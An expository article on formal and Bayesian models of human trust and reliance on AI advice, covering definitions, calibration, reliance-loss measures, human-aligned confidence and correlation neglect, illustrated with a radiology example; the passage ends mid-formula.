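# Formal models of human trust in AI under uncertainty and close human-machine coupling

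## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

A formal model of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a mathematical description of how a person judges an AI system and decides whether to act on its output. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science and human factors (the study of people working with machines) build these models and compare them with what people do when software advises them, steers their car or takes over part of their job. People sometimes follow a system that is wrong or ignore one that is right, and researchers use the models to try to predict both errors and find ways to reduce them.

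A radiologist sees a small nodule on a chest scan and thinks it is benign, but the hospital's AI software marks it as probable cancer. Her trust is her opinion, formed over months of use, of how likely the software is to be right on a scan like this one. Ordering a biopsy because of the mark is reliance. The software's trustworthiness is its actual success rate on nodules of this kind, whether or not anyone at the hospital knows it. Any of these can be high while the others are low. A radiologist with little trust in the software may still order the biopsy because a needle does far less harm than a missed cancer, and one with high trust may pass over the mark because forty patients are waiting.

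### The definitions most models start from

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place trust in a chain taken from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this chain, and reliance is a behaviour it can lead to. Reliance also depends on workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the system on and the operator's confidence in their own skill, so a researcher who infers trust only from how often people follow a system will confuse it with these other influences.

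An older definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), places trust one step after attitude, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. *Trust Us*, a paper on these two much-cited definitions, connects them by treating the willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. With the same opinion of the software, the radiologist might be willing to order a biopsy based on its output but unwilling to remove part of a lung.

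Mayer and colleagues also argue that people seem trustworthy because of their ability (skill in the domain at hand), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts them) and integrity (keeping to principles that the person who trusts them accepts). For machines, Lee and See's counterparts are performance (how well the system has done), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Neither list includes predictability alone. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing bad news. A model of trust therefore needs the probability of a good outcome, which is different from the probability of correctly predicting what the other party will do.

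Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, put the idea into notation:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

TW_y(x) is how trustworthy y really is towards x, and B_x is x's belief about it. Trust is appropriate when the belief matches the actual trustworthiness. For an automated car that has to estimate how far its human driver will follow instructions, the model computes trustworthiness as a weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity. The sum is convenient but fits poorly with the source of these factors, Mayer and colleagues, who thought that a perceived lack of any one of them could undermine trust. With equal weights, a party that scores 0.9 on ability, 0.9 on integrity and 0 on benevolence still gets 0.6, whereas multiplying the three scores would give zero.

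*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system relative to a contract, which is any behaviour, stated or assumed, that the user counts on. Examples include correct predictions, privacy and equal treatment of different groups. A person trusts a system with respect to a contract if they perceive it as capable of keeping the contract and accept vulnerability to what it does. Trust in this sense requires a perceived risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure it.

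Jacovi and colleagues use a causal test to separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if changing the system's capability to keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose a product has an accurate model and an attractive screen design, and users trust it because of the design. Their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse and left the design alone. This may do no harm while the model is accurate, but a software update could make the model worse without reducing users' trust. A single comparison of trust with accuracy can't detect unwarranted trust, so an experimenter has to vary the accuracy and see whether trust changes with it.

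### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define this match for a given user, system and scenario. To see why the scenario matters, suppose the radiologist's software is right on 95% of scans from the hospital's new machine and 65% of scans from the old one, and half the scans come from each. If she expects 80% accuracy every time, her trust is correct on average, but too low for the new machine and too high for the old one. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks resolution, meaning that it changes little or not at all in response to large differences in capability. They use the term specificity for how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023),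 in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace research on calibration back to a 1987 model by Muir and find that the field still has no single definition of appropriate trust.

The usual names for the failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. (They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the remaining workers will perform.) Lee and See give two examples of misuse. Pilots did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

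Two tendencies make these failures more likely. Automation bias is favouring an automated suggestion over contrary information from another source, even when that information is correct. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a machine's judgement even where it is as good as a person's or better. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes a study by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of participants signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for one by a human provider, and most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. What people say about machines is a poor guide to whether they will use them. Lee and See report research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated ones.

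### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers think the word "trust" should not be used to describe software. Most of them define trust as reliance plus some extra factor, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains, and the disagreement is over whether a machine can provide that factor.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. He compares two cases. Stan, a burglar, relies on Jane to leave her house at nine on Monday, as she has every Monday for a month. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, relies on the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. The difference seems to lie in motive, since Brendan's doctor cares about him and Jane has never heard of Stan. The political theorist Russell Hardin applied this distinction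 to machines, writing that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton even if it served his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. The way people assign blame supports the same conclusion. If I trust a doctor, the doctor acquires an obligation to me, but when software misses a tumour and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital rather than the software. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, also concludes that AI cannot be trusted, and worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

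The best reply is that although software has no motives, people ascribe intentions to AI systems, which they don't do with simple tools such as a stool. In the discussion that closes *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues give this as their reason for modelling trust rather than reliance. Mayer and colleagues' definition also requires only that the trusting person perceive the other party as acting with volition. Some evidence also suggests that trust influences how people use machines. In an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they took to be another operator (in fact the same controller). Trust was more closely related to delegation when they thought the partner was a machine. However, one social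 factor, how trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared, affected delegation to the supposed human but not to the machine.

Ryan argues that this kind of trust is misplaced. He may well be right, but misplaced trust still affects how people behave, so a model that predicts behaviour has to include it.

The choice shows up in the mathematics. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites a definition of mere reliance as acting in light of the probability that a technology will perform successfully. On that view a model needs one probability p, a gain G if the system succeeds and a loss L if it fails. A person relies when

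pG − (1 − p)L

exceeds the value of deciding alone. If trust is something more, the cause of failure matters as well as its frequency. Let f be the probability of an honest fault and r the probability of failure through someone's bad faith, with f + r = 1 − p, and let b be the extra cost of being betrayed. The expression becomes

pG − fL − r(L + b)

and reduces to the simpler one when b is zero. This suggests a test: hold p, G and L fixed, and tell some participants that the failures come from faults and others that they come from a developer serving its own interests. If the second group relies less, a model with p alone leaves something out. The something would be betrayal by the developer, since a robot, as *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) maintains, can disappoint a person but cannot strictly speaking betray one.

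### What a model has to be uncertain about

The radiologist does not know whether the nodule is cancer. This is uncertainty about the world, and she would have it even without software.

She is also unsure how reliable the software is on this scan, even if she knows its average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question. One errs at random and is useless. The other is more likely to be right on some recognisable types of case than on others, and a user who knows which types has good reason to trust it on those cases.

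Her own ability is uncertain too, and it matters because the software only has to be better than she is on this case to be worth relying on. Lee and See mention a driving study in which people had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves, and this combination raised their workload.

Finally, she may wonder about the developer's aims. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. A vendor that fears lawsuits over missed cancers might set its software to mark more nodules than a doctor would want. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer's aims out of their model. They class it as trust between people, with the machine as a proxy, and say that their test for warranted trust does not apply to it.

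### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Most models express these uncertainties as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' rule, which gives the updated probability of a claim given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

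Suppose the radiologist reads the scan herself and puts the probability of cancer at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of benign nodules, so its mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If it marks this nodule, she should multiply her odds by 9, which gives 1 to 1, or a 50% probability of cancer.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the mark = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

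With natural logarithms, −2.20 + 2.20 = 0. A log-odds of zero means a 50% probability of cancer, while positive values favour cancer and negative values count against it. Each piece of evidence has a weight, and these weights can be added like this only if the software's evidence is independent of hers given the true diagnosis, which is doubtful when both have examined the same image.

The probability that a marked patient has cancer depends on how common cancer is among the people screened, as well as on the software. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, the same mark moves the odds from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Eleven of every twelve marks are false alarms, although the software is no worse than before. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition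 is when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

The same calculation can include doubt about the software. Suppose the radiologist, whose patient's nodule has a 10% prior probability of being cancer, thinks there is an even chance that the software fails on images from this scanner and marks half of them whatever they contain. The probability of a mark is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the nodule is cancer, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it is benign. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 2.33, the weight of the mark drops from 2.20 to 0.85, and the probability of cancer after a mark is about 21% instead of 50%. Whether 21% is enough for a biopsy depends on the harm of a biopsy and the harm of a missed cancer, so a standard for appropriate reliance must include those harms as well as the probability.

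## Measuring reliance against a rational decision-maker

In most experiments, researchers count accepting wrong AI advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, still uses this definition. Researchers can apply it easily because they have the correct answers, but a radiologist doesn't have the answer when she decides whether to order a biopsy.

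### Grading by hindsight

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the rule into two numbers. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their answer. The researchers drop every case in which person and AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether someone who keeps a shared answer is relying on the AI or on themselves. From the rest they compute

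relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong

A perfect score is 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it, partly because some AI errors are random and have no pattern that a person could learn.

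In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little, from about 72% to 69%. Without highlighting, participants therefore switched to right advice only 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They could hardly tell right advice from wrong, and mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The gap between the two switching rates is better evidence of discrimination than either rate alone, and it widened to about eight points with highlighting.

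*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the rule itself, which it calls outcome-graded reliance. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, a bank officer approves both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the rule, the officer relied appropriately on the AI for the first loan and over-relied on it for the second, though nothing distinguished the two when the officer approved them. Similarly, if a person who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to err, it would be odd to call the person's decision a mistake in judgement.

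Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, means following the AI when a person should expect it to do better than they would. That expectation depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the two track records can do no better than to always follow whichever party has the better one. Knowing details of the case can improve on this. For example, an experienced photographer overrides the camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to fail. The advice itself can also help. If the AI is known to give few false positives, a "yes" needs less checking than a "no".

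Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the common definition can also diagnose the same team in contradictory ways. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person follows the AI 80% of the time, with no sense of when it is right. They accept 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and reject 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a score of 62. That is more than the 30 they would have scored alone but less than the AI's 70, so they should have followed it more. Yet their errors include 24 cases of over-reliance and only 14 of under-reliance, which suggests they should have followed it less. If a trainer acted on that count and got them to follow the AI 60% of the time, their score would fall to 54.

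### Two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues replace hindsight with a comparison to an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person. They separate three roles. A human and an AI each recommend an answer, y_H and y_AI, and a decision-maker sees both recommendations and the details of the case and picks one. Usually the human recommender and the decision-maker are one person at two moments. If a is the final answer, the reliance level is

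γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

In data, this is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. The study also reports a cruder measure, the share of all final answers that match the AI's, which includes answers the person would have reached anyway.

Let S(a, y) be the payoff from answer a when the truth is y. The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always siding with the human or always siding with the AI:

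R₀ = max{E[S(y_H, y)], E[S(y_AI, y)]}

The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of someone who knows the true probabilities and chooses case by case, given the information v:

R = E[max{E[S(y_H, y) | v], E[S(y_AI, y) | v]}]

The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the value of rational complementation, the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two sources instead of always using the same one. The benchmark also sets the appropriate reliance level, which is how often the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI when the two sources disagree. An explanation computed from the case and the advice doesn't raise R, because the ideal decision-maker already uses all the information in them, so it can help only by bringing real people's performance closer to R.

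A real person who scores B may fall short of R because they follow the AI too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues compute Rₘ(γ), the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. An ideal decision-maker held to that level would rank the cases by the AI's expected advantage and follow it from the top of the list until the quota ran out. Then

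reliance loss = (R − Rₘ(γ)) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ(γ) − B) / Δ

Both are measured in units of payoff, because the distance between two reliance levels can be misleading. For example, if the human and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level earns the same payoff, so no level is a mistake.

Suppose the radiologist and her software disagree about 100 nodules, and each correct decision is worth one point. The software is right on 90% of the 60 clear images and 30% of the 40 blurred ones. Always following it earns 54 + 12 = 66 points. The rational policy is to follow it on the clear images and overrule it on the blurred ones, which earns 54 + 28 = 82 points. Δ is therefore 16, and the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

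Now suppose she follows the software on 60% of the clear images and 60% of the blurred ones. On the clear images she gets 32.4 points from following and 2.4 from overruling, and on the blurred ones 7.2 and 11.2, for a total of 53.2. She would have scored higher by following the software every time. Her reliance level is ideal, so all of her loss is discrimination loss.

| How she uses the software | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
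| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows on clear images only | 60% | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows on all clear and half the blurred | 80% | 74 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 66 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0% | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Follows on 60% of each kind | 60% | 53.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

Even a perfectly rational decision-maker gets 18 nodules wrong. She accepts wrong advice on 6 clear images and rejects correct advice on 12 blurred ones, so by the hindsight rule she both over-relies and under-relies. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would each be about 82%, and no training could raise both without giving her new information.

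Schemmer and colleagues recognize that their ideal of 1 and 1 is unreachable, and instead call reliance appropriate when the team outperforms both the person and the AI. This condition, complementarity, is an awkward definition of appropriate reliance. In this example a score of 67 would pass, though it is 15 points below the best achievable score. Where the AI is better on every kind of case, no team can pass, because the best a person can do is follow the AI every time, which only matches its score. Fok and Weld add that reliance graded in hindsight can look perfect while the team does badly. They imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes with 10% accuracy, but whose explanations always let two people, Avery and Blake, tell when it is right. Both follow the AI when it is right and otherwise answer alone. Their reliance is nearly flawless, but Avery's team gets 82% right and Blake's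 55%, because Avery is the better classifier.

### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to detect fake hotel reviews with different amounts of AI help. Lai and Tan found that people did better, and accepted more of the advice, when they received more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis shows that the AI alone outscored the assisted participants in almost every condition, and that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human's opinion, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding complementarity.

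Showing participants the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of influential words, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the advice relates to the truth. But the same figure applies to every review, so it isn't obvious how it would help anyone tell one review from another.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The re-analysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly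 all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so persuading participants to trust the AI somewhat less on every question would have improved their performance by almost nothing.

In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others answered before seeing it and then revised their answers. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss, effects that can't be separated by measuring accuracy alone.

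More recent work gives other reasons to keep the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When an AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the possible gain from an AI by how much its information adds to what the person already has. In its crowdsourced experiment, an AI with more of this complementary information improved people's decisions more.

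Computing R requires the true probability that each party is right given everything on the screen, which no experimenter knows. If every case is a different text, averaging can't supply an estimate because each combination of signals occurs only once. Guo and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds for R. For the upper bound, they treat the collected data as the true distribution, which amounts to giving the ideal decision-maker the correct answers. For the lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters and find the best policy for each cluster, using held-out data to check that the clusters aren't too fine.

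The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. In the radiologist's example, the answer sheet would raise the benchmark from 82 to 100, while a clustering that mixed clear and blurred images would lower it to 66. The upper bound also brings back some of the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. Under that bound, the ideal reliance level would become 66%, so the radiologist who follows the software 60% of the time would appear to under-rely, and part of her discrimination loss would be due to bad luck. Guo and colleagues report their main results with the upper bound but reached the same conclusions with clustered signals. The finding about Bansal's participants is therefore fairly robust in direction, but much less so in size.

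### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

To discriminate, a person needs some clue to which cases the AI handles well, usually a confidence value. Engineers try to calibrate these values (as distinct from calibrating a person's trust), so that among all patients for whom the AI gives a 70% chance of benefiting from a treatment, 70% benefit. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a sensible person may be unable to make the best decisions even when the values are perfectly calibrated.

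The paper defines a sensible person as someone whose decisions are monotone. If a doctor would treat a patient at a given level of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat if either were higher. The proof uses a small example with three levels of confidence for the human and three for the AI. The table below illustrates it with probabilities of 20% and 80%. Each cell gives the share of patients who would benefit from treatment, and the six combinations are equally common.

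| Doctor's confidence | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | none | none |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | none |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the figure it shows. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the share of her patients who benefit rises from 20% when her confidence is low to 50% when it is moderate and 60% when it is high. If treating someone who won't benefit is as bad as failing to treat someone who will, the best policy is to treat only the patients in the three 80% cells, and it is right for 80% of patients. But when the AI shows 50%, this means treating the patients she is moderately confident about and refusing those she is highly confident about, which no monotone policy does. The best monotone policy also treats the patients in the high-confidence 20% cell, and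 is right for only 70%.

The AI's figures are correct on average across the doctor's confidence levels but wrong within individual levels. This can happen even when the AI extracts the exact probability from its own data, because the doctor's confidence also reflects information the AI lacks. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would handle this case easily because they would know the whole table. The two papers use "rational" in different senses. The theorem matters because a working doctor is unlikely to discover a pattern that contradicts both her own confidence and the AI's.

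The remedy is a condition called human alignment. Write h for the person's confidence that the answer is yes and b for the AI's. The two are perfectly aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′)

In words, more confidence on either side never goes with a lower chance of yes. Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. If violations are no larger than α, apart from a small fraction of cases, some monotone policy comes within

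α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the optimum, where u(t, y) is the payoff from decision t when the truth is y. With one point for a right decision and none for a wrong one, the bracket equals 2.5, so an α of 0.04 limits the loss to 0.1 points per decision. Engineers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the table, the AI would then show 20% or 80% as appropriate, and the doctor could simply follow it. The catch is that the AI has to learn how confident she is before it shows her anything.

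Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising US cities and guessing incomes from census data. People's confidence rose and fell with the AI's regardless of what they had thought before, as the theory assumes. Assisted participants outperformed the AI only on the cities task, where alignment was best. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet there they almost equalled the AI (79.9% against 80.0% on a standard measure of how well predictions separate yes from no). On paintings, where alignment was much better, they trailed it by 4.7 points. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, they can't establish whether better alignment improves performance, and the researchers called for an experiment that varies alignment within one task.

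*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. All three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' own by rigging which cards they saw. The largest alignment violation was 0.2 in the worst-aligned group, 0.1 in the second and 0.06 in the third, where the cards were not rigged. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points.

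Some of that difference may have arisen because the rigging in the worst-aligned group pulled people's evidence towards the AI's figure, so the AI contradicted their first guesses less often and had fewer chances to correct them. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because it saw cards rigged the same way but had an AI that the researchers had realigned by multicalibration. The largest violation dropped from 0.2 to 0.12, and players chose the best guess only about 2 points more often. Alignment probably helps, but this attempt to repair it in an existing AI helped only a little.

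Alignment may matter more over many decisions. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how quickly someone can learn the best policy from experience. Without alignment, a learner has to find out what to do for each combination of their own confidence level and the AI's. With alignment, they need to learn only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of their own, which in the card game means 4 cut-offs instead of 52 combinations. Over T decisions without alignment, the total shortfall from the best policy grows in the worst case at least as fast as √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, the shortfall grows at most on the order of √(|H|·T·log T), regardless of the number of AI levels.

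On data from the card game and three of the four earlier tasks, algorithms that assumed such cut-offs learned faster than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The census income task was the exception, because the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. No one has shown that people learn the same way as these algorithms. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, but a radiologist may never find out the truth about the nodules she chose not to biopsy.

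### First judgements and third answers

All the measures that start from disagreement require knowing what the person would have decided alone. Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own prediction and also consult the advice, and they warn that someone who ignores the AI, or copies it without thinking, will distort the measurement. An experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the advice, but Fogliato's participants behaved differently when they had to answer first, so this procedure changes the behavior being measured and may well make people look more careful than they are at work. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the related warning that reliance can't be inferred from agreement, so these measures leave out every case where the AI and the person make the same mistake.

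The framework still applies to some real workplaces, because the person who makes the human recommendation need not be the one who decides. For example, a junior radiologist might write the first reading, and a senior radiologist might choose between it and the software's. The framework is much less useful where a person and a machine produce an answer together and there is no separate human judgement.

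The restriction to two answers, the human's or the AI's, is more serious. On a test question with four options, both can be wrong, and a person who reconsiders because of the disagreement may find the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they count them as collaboration rather than reliance. When answers are numerical, the problem arises in almost every case. If a valuer thinks a house is worth 300,000 and the AI estimates 400,000, the sensible answer may well be 350,000, but the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework can only choose one of the two figures. A person who splits the difference could beat this "rational benchmark", which would then no longer be an upper limit on performance. The same applies to Fogliato's participants when they gave probabilities of re-arrest instead of a yes or no. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the limit and leave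 continuous answers to later work.

Researchers already have a measure for such answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as weight of advice, the extent to which a person moves towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The valuer who settles on 350,000 has a weight of 0.5. This weight measures how far people move toward the AI's estimate, but not whether they should have moved more or less. That depends on how much the AI's estimate adds to the person's own evidence, which in turn depends on how accurate each is and how much their information overlaps.

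## Combining one's own evidence with the AI's

Adding log-likelihood ratios is right for independent evidence, but when a person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, addition counts the shared part twice.

Suppose a nodule is as likely to be cancer as not before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist sees an irregular edge, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds of cancer, and a small diameter, which subtracts 0.6, so her total is +0.4. The software detects the same edge (+1.0) and a texture common in benign nodules (−0.9), so its total is +0.1. Both totals favour cancer, but both include the same edge. Counting it once gives 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.5, a probability of 38%. Adding the totals would count it twice and give +0.5, a probability of 62%.

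If the software shows only its total, the radiologist can't make this correction because she doesn't know which part of it is shared. The best she can do is learn how much the two sources overlap on average and give both totals less weight. If the sources are equally informative and share a fraction λ of their evidence, the right weight for each total is 1/(1 + λ). She therefore just adds the totals when there is no overlap. When the overlap is complete, the totals are identical and each gets a weight of 1/2, so the weighted sum equals her own total.

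With discounting, the software's result can make the radiologist less sure of cancer even when it also favors cancer. Suppose λ is 0.8, her evidence gives log-odds of 2 (88%), and the software's gives 0.5 (62%). Adding them would give 2.5 (92%), but the right answer is 2.5/1.8 = 1.39 (80%). Her confidence should fall because the software's evidence includes most of hers but supports cancer much less strongly.

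Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. One way to avoid it is to combine the evidence with a formula. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a Bayesian model that merges human and machine classifications and accounts for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. The model implies conditions under which a mixed team is more accurate than a team of several people or several algorithms. Intuitively, two similar algorithms probably share more evidence with each other than either shares with a person. For the same reason, someone less accurate than the AI may still improve the combined answer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* investigates this possibility with language models that predict the results of neuroscience studies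 better than people do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues assumes the model's parameters are known, and argues that uncertainty about them may be one reason complementarity is hard to achieve in practice.

In most workplaces, the person combines their own evidence with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to an AI can never reduce the expected performance of someone who combines evidence perfectly. The AI is less valuable to such a person when its evidence overlaps more with theirs or when they have more expertise. If real people do worse with an AI than without it, the cause must be how they use it.

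### A worker who double-counts

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a worker answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of cues, such as the irregular edge, and the worker and the AI each have access to some of them. Each cue is a noisy, normally distributed signal, independent of the others given the true answer.

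A party's capability, τ, is the total informativeness of its cues. Its log-likelihood ratio then has an average size of τ in the direction of the truth and a variance of 2τ, and someone who decides on that evidence alone is right with probability

Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 0.5 gives 69.1%.

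Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Correlation awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much of the overlap the worker notices, so that she acts as if the overlap were αλ. Trust, β, multiplies the weight she gives the AI. Writing ℓ_H and ℓ_A for the two log-likelihood ratios, her final log-odds are w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A, with

w_H = (τ_H − τ_A αλ) / (τ_H − τ_A α²λ²)

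w_A = β × τ_H (1 − αλ) / (τ_H − τ_A α²λ²)

These are the ideal Bayesian weights when α = β = 1. If α = 0, which is complete correlation neglect, she computes ℓ_H + βℓ_A.

The trust parameter β is a weight inferred from the worker's behaviour, so it is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude. A β below 1 means that she treats the AI's probabilities as too extreme and shrinks them. β is separate from her belief about how capable the AI is, which Kong and colleagues show would have no effect on someone who neglects the overlap. In their model the AI reports a calibrated probability, and a weak AI reports probabilities close to 50%, so the report already reflects the AI's capability.

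Her accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ))

The numerator is the average shift towards the truth, and the denominator is the noise. Overlap appears on its own only in the last term, which is the penalty for double-counting because it adds noise without adding to the shift.

### Complementarity, impairment and automation

Comparing this accuracy with that of the worker alone and the AI alone gives three regions. For complete neglect, the boundaries are

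lower threshold = τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

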